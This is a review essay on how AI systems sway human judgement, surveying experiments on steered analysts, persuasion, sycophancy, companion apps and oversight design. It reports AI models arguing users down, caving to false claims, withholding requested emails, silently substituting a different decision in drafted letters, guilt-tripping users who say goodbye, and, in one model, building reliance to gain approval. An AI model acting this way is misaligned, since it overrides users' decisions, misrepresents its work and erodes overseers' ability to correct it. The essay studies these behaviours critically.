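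Many of the analysts may have had no view on some of these choices, and it's easy to accept a sensible suggestion on something you haven't thought about. But the agent also moved people who had already taken a side. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, analysts switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The 6% is a baseline for how often analysts change their minds without the agent disagreeing.

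The agent's preference about the final recommendation had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. After adjustment for the analysts' characteristics, the difference was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069), even though, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, the test was one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach.

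Even so, the analysts had not necessarily taken back control at the end. The cooperative wanted productivity to rise by about 3–4% before it would extend the programme, and the earlier choices affected whether the estimate reached that level. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four choices of method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could ignore the agent's view of the programme, rely on her own estimate, and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the coin flips.

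### Whose recommendation was it?

The analysts later remembered most of their choices accurately, but in the final questionnaire 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who said it played the leading role. When asked to justify their choices, 77% used at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

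These figures are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. A specialist who chose independently to compare changes instead of levels would probably use some of the standard arguments for that method too. To know how much of the 77% is due to the agent, we would need to know how often analysts used the same arguments when their agent had argued for the other option. The near-verbatim answers are harder to explain without the agent. The 15% is weak evidence because people who are asked why they chose a method normally give reasons instead of naming whoever suggested it, and they may leave that person out without having forgotten them.

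It also isn't clearly wrong for an analyst to call the recommendation her own, since she could have refused every suggestion and is responsible for the result. TecnoAndroid makes the related point that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't by itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. I think this is right about any single choice. But a reader of her report would want to know that the productivity measure depended on which agent she happened to get, and they usually couldn't learn that from her explanation. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

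Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence. The questionnaire supports this. If people who claim ownership and people who credit the agent were equally influenced, their answers can't show who needs a second opinion. Confidence doesn't help either, since Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the rest.

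According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the influence either. With only 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. All of them were specialists, so the study can't show how experts compare with beginners.

Eleven more analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who had an agent. The median time was 90 minutes without an agent and 65 with one. The 11 were less experienced on average and had chosen their own group, so the difference may not be due to the AI. Still, an agent could improve people's work even if it narrows their choices.

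According to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*, Anthropic also acknowledges that the study covered a single task and that the researchers deliberately set the agents to favour an option. An ordinary agent might present both sides or have no consistent preference. The analysts made all these choices while the agent was available, so the results don't show what they would do in their next analysis without it. Someone who thinks a method was her own idea seems more likely to use it again, but the study didn't test that.

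### Conversations that users liked

Experiments like these create the influence they measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic and researchers from the University of Toronto looked for it in ordinary use by analysing about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions* that the conversations came from a single week in December 2025.

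The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment. Anthropic explains that an AI can leave people less able to form accurate beliefs, make value judgements that are really their own, or act in line with their values. For example, an AI might confirm someone's false theory about a neighbour, or write a message to a partner that the person sends unchanged and later regrets.

Serious cases were rare. Tech Digest puts the rate at one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 for distorted actions, or roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million. These rates mostly cover conversations with the potential to distort beliefs or actions, because the researchers could read what people typed but couldn't see what they later believed or did. The rates could be too high if many users ignored the AI, or too low if the damage only became visible after the conversation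 ended.

The paper found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the people affected rate these conversations positively at first. Illingworth goes further and claims that the conversations people approved of most were the ones disempowering them. That doesn't follow, because if one conversation in 1,300 is seriously distorting, such conversations make up a tiny part of those that users liked, even if every one of them got a positive rating.

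The ratings were different when there were signs that the influence had taken effect. If users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted someone else's, the share of positive ratings fell below the usual level. If they appeared to have adopted a false belief, they kept rating the conversations favourably. Only some users rate their conversations, so neither pattern is precise, but the contrast makes sense. A person who sends a message she didn't mean may learn from the reply that it was a mistake, but someone who has adopted a false belief often gets no such reply, and the belief seems as true to her as her other beliefs.

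## How do AI systems behave when a user overrules them or leaves?

When a radiologist rejects a mark that software has made on a scan, the software does nothing more. A chatbot responds when a user overrules it, and it can talk the user out of the decision, agree too readily, or do something other than what the user decided. Its response can therefore add to any influence its suggestion already had. Current models differ a lot in how they respond to being overruled, and the study that has drawn the most attention used a model from 2023.

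### Arguing harder when challenged

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The consultants questioned GPT-4's advice, and it argued back. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the replies.

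When consultants challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave them more statistics and information to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to check GPT-4's output, so they may be a subset of the 244, but neither writer explains the difference.

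The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the model is dated, that the task may not have had a correct answer, and that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's judgement. This last point matters more, because a good adviser should defend a sound recommendation. Many of the consultants also asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, and a system asked for reasons will naturally produce more of them. A better test would use questions with known answers and compare how the model responds to challenges when it is right and when it is wrong.

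Walsh describes GPT-4's tactics but not how often they worked. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, suggests that some people are persuaded and others are worn down. A consultant who was persuaded might use the same argument with her next client, while one who gave in from tiredness would have less reason to.

### Giving way too easily

Many tests of newer models check for the opposite fault, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user asserted something false. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 18% of trials.

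A model that gives way to a user can still mislead her by agreeing with her. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and the user tells it that every answer is wrong. It backs down on 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones, or 16 correct answers and 12 incorrect ones. The user is therefore wrong in 16 of the 28 cases (57%) where the AI comes to agree with her. If she treats its agreement as independent confirmation, she will end up more confident in a mistake than if she had overruled a system that didn't respond.

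A model can avoid giving in to false corrections by never changing its answer, but then it ignores valid corrections too. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) measured both faults in models that answer questions about images. Across 32,270 challenges, models abandoned their answers 6 to 73 percentage points more often after a false assertion than in a control condition with no assertion. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best at resisting false assertions but the worst at accepting corrections. xAI's Grok 4.6 resisted false assertions about as well and accepted many more useful corrections. This difference would not be visible in a single figure for how often a model changes its answer.

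*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), the most extensive comparison of current models, tested 60 models from 13 developers between June and September 2026. Each conversation had four scripted turns in which the user kept pressing. In one, a user who claims to teach maths insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, users want a false doctor's note or approval of a risky plan. Newer and more capable models gave way less often (giving way had correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 with a capability index in two sets of conversations). Newer models are nearly always more capable, so the data can't show which of the two matters.

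The way models held their position depended more on their developer. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of the consequences and offer an alternative. OpenAI's models named feelings and warned of consequences less, and Google's more often cited their own rules or their nature as an AI. Claude models helped run the analysis and served as two of the six automated coders, but the differences between developers remained when Parikh left out each developer's own coders in turn.

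However, holding firm is not always the better response. In one scenario, a user is leaving nursing school in her last semester to run an online shop that made $2,000 last month. After two warnings, she asks the AI to just be happy for her. Models gave way in 83% of these conversations, including every one with a GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 model. In the example Parikh prints, GPT-6 Sol congratulates the user and apologises for having dwelt on the risks. The scoring counts this as giving up its position, though Parikh acknowledges that a reasonable person might do the same.

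The multiplication has a correct answer, and a model that accepts 54 leaves the user worse informed. Leaving nursing school is the student's own decision, and she has heard the warning twice. A third and fourth warning would give her no new information, so if they changed her mind, it would probably be through pressure. But an apology can also influence her, because it may suggest the warnings were mistaken. The model could instead stop repeating its advice without taking it back.

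*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found that newer models were better at resisting appeals to their relationship with the user, but the researchers eventually got every model they tested to withdraw a basic claim. The most resistant models gave in after the researchers pointed out the models' rhetorical moves.

### When the assistant holds users to an earlier decision

A model can also override a user's current instruction, without her permission, because of what it has inferred about her over many earlier exchanges. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) calls this relational schema lock-in. It differs from sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to what the user says now.

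Yang collected 118 public reports of related behaviour. In one, a user who had already announced several "final" attempts that day asked for one last image prompt. The assistant refused, listed the earlier attempts and accused the user of procrastinating.

To test this under controlled conditions, Yang had six models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. The executive defended the decision in some conversations and came to regret it in others. In both cases, he then reversed his position without explanation. For example, after defending the removal, he asked the model for an email offering Alex the job back. In a second scenario, a founder who had been preparing to list a company on the stock market decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board.

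| Model | Emails and announcements about Alex supplied | Of these, changed without being asked | Email to the board: as asked / different decision / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
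| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

When five of these models received the requests about Alex with no earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130. The conversation must therefore have caused most of the resistance, but not all of it came from sticking to the user's earlier view. Kimi and GLM mainly resisted bringing Alex back and usually agreed to shut him out for good, so they seem to have favored excluding him.

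Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write anything. An executive who had made up her mind therefore had to argue her case again to get a letter written, although many human assistants would also ask what had changed, especially if their boss had spent an hour arguing the opposite.

The changes inside the letters are harder to defend. Most of the changes to letters about Alex added things like apologies or self-blame and left the decision intact. In the second scenario, 36 of the 90 responses were emails announcing a different decision, such as pausing the listing rather than abandoning it. A founder who skimmed such an email could easily miss the change, since the email was addressed to the right people and about the right subject.

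### Which letter people sent

Yang then tested how such responses affect people. In a preregistered experiment, 360 US adults imagined that they had put $10,000 into a startup. They worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest, then sent it. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. Every participant chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

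Each participant received one of six scripted replies from the assistant, chosen at random. In five of them, the assistant wrote the letter, asked permission to give its view first, or resisted in one of three ways. In the sixth, it supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change.

| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Final stated intention was to suspend |
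|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% | 43% |
| Asked permission to give its view | 61% | 0% | 39% | 57% |
| Openly opposed the request | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Questioned it without citing their history | 55% | 0% | 45% | 57% |
| Questioned it using the participant's own earlier reason | 47% | 0% | 53% | 65% |
| Supplied a suspension letter instead | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |

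Every letter sent after the assistant openly resisted carried out the instruction, but the study's design guaranteed this. The assistant supplied no draft when it resisted, and participants who repeated their instruction received the cancellation letter they had asked for, so they never had an unfaithful letter to send. The result doesn't show that open disagreement makes people more careful about what they send.

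With substitution, the wrong letter was already on the screen, and participants could approve it, ask for changes or hold it. They received a cancellation letter only if they pointed out that the decision was wrong. If they asked for a different tone, they got a better-worded suspension letter. The substitution seems to have felt like ordinary help. Participants rated the assistant as questioning their decision hardly more than did those whose assistant had simply complied (2.57 against 2.52 out of 7), while the average for the other four responses was between 4 and 5.

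Open resistance lowered the share of participants who sent the letter they had asked for by about 30 to 40 percentage points. When the assistant asked permission to comment, the share fell by nearly as much, so some people may have stopped because of the extra step rather than the assistant's arguments. Referring to the participant's own earlier reasons had no detectable additional effect.

It is less clear how many people sent a decision they didn't want. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said at the end that they intended to suspend and 11 that they still intended to cancel. Yang cautions that participants stated their final intention after sending the letter. The 34 may have changed their minds before sending it, accepted the new decision without thinking, or changed their stated intention afterwards to match what they had done.

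The 11 are also weaker evidence of deception than they seem. When the assistant complied, 26 of 60 participants ended up saying they wanted to suspend, although only seven had sent nothing. So at least 19 must have sent a cancellation and then said they wanted to suspend, even though the assistant had not substituted a letter. Many participants were apparently unsure about this imaginary investment, and some of the 45 might have chosen a suspension letter if the assistant had openly offered both. An experiment that offered both letters, clearly labeled, would show how many.

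### Keeping people from saying goodbye

Some companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, try to keep users from leaving a conversation. Many of these apps earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps, including Replika and Character.ai, and found that the apps responded to 37% of them with emotionally manipulative messages. A chatbot might make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, or say it had taken a selfie and ask if the user wanted to see it.

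GPT-4o played the user in these chats, exchanging four messages with each companion before saying goodbye, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The 37% therefore applies to short, standardised chats, and the rate could be higher or lower for people with a long attachment to a companion.

When users say goodbye, they give the apps a clear signal to act on. In three sets of conversations between people and chatbots, 12–23% contained a goodbye, as did more than half of some of the longest conversations. The people who talk most to a companion may therefore give it this signal most often.

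In controlled chats with 3,300 US adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline may be very low, since most people do little in a chat after saying goodbye. The extra engagement came from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Writing back to complain counts as engagement, but the same tactics also made people more likely to say they would leave the app for good.

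The tactics can therefore delay a user's exit but still fail to keep the user. One report in Yang's collection describes a lasting effect, in which a user put off a planned deletion after the companion chatbots cried and begged. This is a single anecdote, and the experiments measured what happened just after a goodbye, so neither shows how often such appeals keep people using an app for weeks.

### A model of advice and growing reliance

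These studies cover single conversations, but people may consult the same assistant for years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a longer relationship with an AI that can only give advice. At each step, the person's situation changes according to

next state ~ (1 − ε) × T₀ + ε × D

where T₀ is how things would go if they acted as they would have anyway, D is how things would go if they followed the advice, and ε is the probability that they follow it. If ε is 0.3, they follow the advice 30% of the time and otherwise do what they had in mind. Reliance then changes according to

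ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε makes growth slow down as the person comes to follow nearly everything.

Suppose η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, and someone starts with no reliance. After one message, she follows the advice 10% of the time. After two, she follows it 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18.5% of the time. After ten messages, she stops using the assistant, so η drops to zero and her reliance shrinks by 5% a round.

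| Point in time | Reliance |
|---|---|
| After 5 rounds of use | 37% |
| After 10 rounds of use | 54% |
| 10 rounds after stopping | 32% |
| 20 rounds after stopping | 19% |

Ten rounds after stopping, more than half of her reliance remains. But the 32% is her probability of following the next piece of advice if she goes back to the assistant. While the assistant gives no advice, the model assumes that she acts exactly as she would have before she ever used it. The model therefore can't represent the people who repeated an AI's errors on tissue images after it was switched off. Oberman also leaves out fading skills, changes in what people want, and cases where someone uses advice to form a different plan of their own.

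In the model, past advice can also have a lasting effect by leaving people in a situation they can't undo. Suppose an AI recommends an irreversible mistake every round, and a person follows the advice only 10% of the time. Her chance of avoiding the mistake for 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Neither keeping reliance low nor ending the relationship repairs the damage.

Oberman then asks when an AI that aims for users' approval would deliberately build reliance. In his example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 units now. It also raises the person's reliance by up to 0.01, which adds the same amount to approval in every later round, with each round counting for 95% of the one before. If the AI sends such a message at the start of a 15-round session, it gains about 0.097 in later approval, less than the 0.1 it loses. In a 16-round session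 it gains about 0.102, so building reliance raises its total approval. A safety test that uses only short sessions could therefore miss a system that would build reliance in longer ones.

The exact figure of 15 rounds comes from numbers that Oberman chose for illustration. The general result assumes that people who rely more on an AI also rate it higher. It also requires an AI that plans ahead to win approval, which no experiment in the paper tests. Finally, it assumes that each new session starts with the person's reliance back at zero. Wiping an assistant's memory would reset their reliance only if people also lost their habits.

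The conclusion that people lose power as they rely more on an AI depends partly on how power is defined. Oberman measures it by what people could still secure if the AI gave them the worst possible advice. By this standard, someone who always follows an excellent adviser has lost power even if she gets everything she wanted. This is a reasonable way to assess risk, but losing power in this sense doesn't necessarily mean she is worse off.

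The assumption that building reliance lowers users' immediate approval is also doubtful, because Claude users rated potentially disempowering conversations favourably. If users immediately like messages that build reliance, training an AI on their approval would reward these messages even in very short sessions, and limiting the length of conversations would no longer remove the incentive to send them.

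## Which designs leave people with a judgement of their own?

Several designs make people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes while they are using it. Far fewer studies have tested how people judge once the AI is turned off, and a design that helps during use may not help afterwards. For example, a radiologist who has to read each scan before seeing the AI's marks may catch more of its errors, but her own sense of what looks suspicious may still drift towards the AI's over the following weeks.

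### Two meanings of "human first"

A hospital could have a radiologist judge each scan before she sees the AI's reading of it. It could also have her practise for a year before it installs the AI. People call both designs "human first", but the evidence for judging each case first is stronger.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which student teachers chose teaching plans for classroom scenarios and reasons for those plans. Those who chose before seeing the AI's recommendation agreed with experts more often than those who saw it first, and repeated its misleading recommendations less often. The advantage was concentrated in scenarios where the AI was wrong. Participants who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than a group with no AI, but the comparison is rough because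 that group followed a different procedure.

Choosing a plan may have given the student teachers something to check the AI's answer against. They may also have stuck to their first choice, which is less useful because people who do that ignore good advice as well as bad.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. Participants who judged a case before receiving incorrect AI support came closer to what the testimonies indicated than participants who judged it afterwards. But this compares judgements made without AI to judgements made after bad advice, so it mainly confirms that bad advice makes judgements worse. Showing that judging first helps would require comparing the two groups' final judgements, after both had seen the AI's assessment.

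Some software already enforces this order. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that makes reviewers complete their own evaluation before seeing the AI's, then displays the two side by side. Recording a first answer also lets an organisation calculate each reviewer's weight of advice and see who moves towards the AI, and on what kinds of case.

However, answering before the AI doesn't necessarily protect a person's judgement of the next case. Glickman and Sharot had participants do this on each of 300 trials, and their initial answers still drifted towards the AI's bias. This happened even though they had first done 150 trials alone, during which they lost a small bias of their own, calling 52% of the sets of faces sad in the first block and 49% in the rest. The AI can't influence an answer given before its reply, but the reply then acts as feedback on that answer.

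A stricter design would never show the first reader the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* examines a procedure of this kind, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose both people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first reader and the AI are both right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases. They disagree in 29%, and the second reader gets 80% of those right, so the final decision is right in

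0.68 + 0.29 × 0.80 ≈ 91%

of cases. The cost is a second reading of nearly a third of the scans. The gain also depends on independence, and it would shrink if the readers came to make the AI's mistakes. Keeping the AI's answers from the first reader should help prevent that, but the comparison in *Beyond AI advice* is about the accuracy of the joint decisions, not about how people judge after months of working this way.

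There is less evidence that practising the whole task beforehand helps. It gave no visible protection in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, where errors on the images that the AI mislabelled rose from 7% to 37% once the AI came on. Individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about 11 percentage points, but practice didn't come close to preventing the rise.

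Practice may still be useful. The task was easy, and people who already get 93% of the critical images right have little left to learn, unlike a trainee radiologist. To find out whether practice helps people recover afterwards, researchers would need a group that works alone, then with the AI, then alone again.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick reactions so that they have to reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to do this. Before a radiologist can accept an AI tool's diagnosis, for example, the tool might require her to name another possible diagnosis or explain why its suggestion could be wrong. According to the paper, earlier research found that making people consider why a suggestion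 might be wrong reduced overreliance more than standard explanations did. People often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

The frustration is a practical problem. A prompt that added 30 seconds to each of 60 daily scans would take up half an hour of the radiologist's day, mostly on scans that the AI reads correctly. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that people using consumer products or making routine decisions typically abandon systems that demand this much thought. It also reports that the people who benefited most in one set of experiments were already inclined to reason things through, so the prompts may do least for the people who need them most.

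Making people ask for help is a milder form of the same idea, since they have to notice that they need it. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared this with automatic help. Sixty-six people solved puzzles in which they slid cars around a board to free a red one. They started each puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent per second, plus 5 cents for every move the AI made. In one mode, they clicked a button to get help. In the other, the AI took over after they were idle for a period they chose in advance. Both modes had a button to stop the AI.

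People performed about equally well in the two modes, but they viewed the AI more favourably when it stepped in by itself. A company that chose between the modes by user ratings would pick the one that requires less initiative from users. Neither those ratings nor performance with the AI's help can show which mode leaves people better at solving puzzles alone.

The evidence for cognitive forcing in general has the same gap, because it comes from measuring how often people follow an AI that is still there. A radiologist who has explained her doubts about hundreds of marks might keep questioning her own readings afterwards, or she might learn to think hard only when prompted. Testing her without the AI or the prompts could show which had happened.

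### Evidence and hints in place of an answer

An AI can also help people reach their own judgement without recommending an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes one version, which the computer scientist Tim Miller calls "evaluative AI". The system gives evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the judgement to the person. For a spot on a scan, it might point out that the smooth border suggests a scar but that growth since last year suggests otherwise. Weighing this evidence takes more effort than accepting or rejecting a mark the AI has placed on the scan, so the paper describes the approach as best suited to rare, high-stakes decisions.

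The system can still steer people through the evidence it selects. If it lists four signs of a tumour and one of a scar, nearly all radiologists will see that the list points to a tumour. Research also hasn't yet established that the approach protects people's standards. Benk and Miller's experiment with word puzzles did not show an advantage over plain recommendations, and it didn't test people after the AI was removed.

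*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) looked at what people learned from such help when answering questions about nutrition. Some participants received only an explanation, such as that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, and had to work out which answer it supported. They learned from the explanations, but participants who also received a recommendation did not, even when they had given their own answer first. This supports withholding the answer, though a fact about milk is much easier to teach in a sentence than the ability to recognise a tumour.

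Hints work on a similar principle, but neither the fraction experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* nor Bastani's study of mathematics classes settled whether people given hints later work better alone than people given answers.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, distinguishes between handing over a task and handing over the practice that builds a skill. This distinction may be more useful than the one between hints and answers. A radiologist loses little if the AI types her reports. If it also decides where on the scan she looks, she loses practice that she needs in order to check the AI.

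### Finding out whether the AI was right

People don't learn much from experience with a bad AI unless they get feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to an assistant that was mostly helpful, mixed or unhelpful. When they received feedback after each conversation, they learned to rely on the unhelpful assistant less than on the helpful one. In a second experiment, 128 people had the same conversations without feedback. All three kinds of assistant were still highly persuasive on the final trials, and people's reliance did not change systematically as they gained experience.

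Feedback therefore helps people decide when to listen to an AI, but this doesn't show what happens to their judgement without the AI. Cabitza and Vicente tested medical students after the AI had gone, but their results can't show whether feedback helped the students learn a hidden rule or just made them more inclined to say "positive".

Radiologists rarely get such quick feedback. A hospital could provide it by mixing in old scans whose outcome it knows and revealing the answer after each one. With six of these scans a day, a weakness in the AI that affects 5% of cases would come up about once every three days. The hospital could include more of those cases, but then its radiologists might think that the AI is wrong more often than it is, or that tumours are more common. It would have to tell them that the practice scans are not a typical sample.

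### When an explanation discourages overrides

In an experiment with reviewers of innovation proposals, explanations seem to have made the reviewers follow the AI more without improving their decisions, even though an explanation should in theory make it easier to see that a recommendation is wrong.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people make 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. Some reviewers worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Reviewers with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejecting a proposal. Persuasive rationales that were consistent across the criteria increased agreement. Yet reviewers who saw the rationales made no better decisions than those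 who saw only the recommendations.

A 2026 version of the research is more critical of explanations. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI outperformed reviewers without it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the later version, recommendations without narratives improved decisions but recommendations with them did not. The narratives led reviewers to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced, and suppressed what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against a flawed recommendation.

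People can follow an AI more often without their accuracy changing. Suppose the AI is right about 80 proposals out of 100. Without a rationale, reviewers follow 64 of its 80 correct recommendations and 12 of its 20 wrong ones, so they make 64 + 8 = 72 correct decisions. With a rationale, they follow 68 of the correct recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones, so they make 68 + 4 = 72 correct decisions. They now agree with the AI on 84 proposals instead of 76, but they correct only 4 of its mistakes instead of 8, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to have a person there.

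Wright describes the reviewers as experienced, but the Harvard research institute D3 counts 72 experts and 156 non-experts among them. The expert panel used as the benchmark can also be wrong about an unconventional idea. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a proposal may learn nothing from the mistake, since nobody finds out how the idea would have done.

Explanations may work better for people who can check them. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports an experiment in which written explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses beyond the AI's prediction, but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* suggests that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. They tend to accept the AI's answer about a text if checking its reasoning takes as long as reading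 the text. So an arrow pointing to the irregular edge of a spot might be more useful than three paragraphs about it.

These results concern decisions made with the AI's output on the screen. A persuasive rationale could do more lasting harm than a bare label, because a reviewer can remember its argument and apply it to the next proposal. It could also do more good if the argument is sound.

The software could remove a mark from the screen once a radiologist has rejected it, but no study has tested this directly. Removing the mark would stop her from looking back at it while she writes her report, but it wouldn't make her forget it. The experiments with useless advice suggest that a number can influence people even when they have good reason to ignore it. A simple test would be to remove rejected marks for a random half of the radiologists and compare how often each half orders repeat scans.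 The hospital would need to keep a hidden record of the marks in either case, to investigate any missed tumours.

### Taking over from an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as booking travel or writing software, so overruling it involves more than rejecting a suggestion. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found two kinds of control for overruling an agent. Interruption lets the user pause or stop the agent, while takeover lets her do the work herself, for example by using the agent's browser or completing some of its steps.

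Stopping an agent is hard because it may be halfway through a task. If it has cancelled one flight and not yet booked another, an immediate stop leaves the user without a flight. Feng and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent should stop at once or finish the current step, and how the user can safely undo what it has done.

Some agents also have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise them directly on sensitive websites such as banks. Feng and colleagues point out that users may not pay attention even when they have to watch, like drivers who keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander. Asking for approval before each important action has similar limits. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that repeated requests burden people, and that passing a decision to someone doesn't help if they lack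 the context, time or expertise to make it.

Mirsky and colleagues use the example of a personal assistant that organises someone's busy week. Suppose she takes over halfway through. To make her own decisions from there, she would need to know three things:

| What the handover should show | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent has done, and what is still under way | It moved her dentist's appointment to Friday and invited two colleagues to lunch, who haven't replied |
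| What it assumed | She wants her evenings free, judging by last month's calendar |
| Which options it removed | It declined a meeting on Thursday and ignored all trains before 9 a.m. |

Many agents already display their steps, which covers part of this. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that systems also track outstanding commitments as well as progress, and that users be able to challenge an assumption and see how the conclusion changes. Feng and colleagues also describe editable memory, which would let the user delete the guess about her evenings so that the agent doesn't apply it again next week.

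People most easily overlook the options that an agent removed, since a calendar doesn't show a meeting that the agent declined. Ji argues that AI systems influence people by shaping which options seem realistic before they choose, and that the people responsible should acknowledge and repair lost alternatives when an AI-guided path fails. Ji is writing about life decisions such as choosing a career, but the point also applies to smaller ones. In Anthropic's experiment with the farm programme, a handover that listed both defensible options for each choice of method would have shown the specialists what to reconsider.

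The handover should also separate the options the user can restore from those she can't. For example, she can still look up the 8 a.m. train, but the people she was going to meet on Thursday may have made other plans.

A handover note could itself influence its reader. Mirsky and colleagues warn that an AI's stated reasons can leave out factors that affected its answer. The software should therefore take the list of completed actions from its own logs instead of asking the agent to summarise them, and should list the removed options without ranking them. The user could also write down what she wants before reading the note. These measures are reasonable, but Feng and colleagues base their recommendations on a survey of interfaces, and researchers have yet to show that people who receive such a handover make more independent decisions.

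### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk AI system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias and to override or stop the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the radiologist's software.

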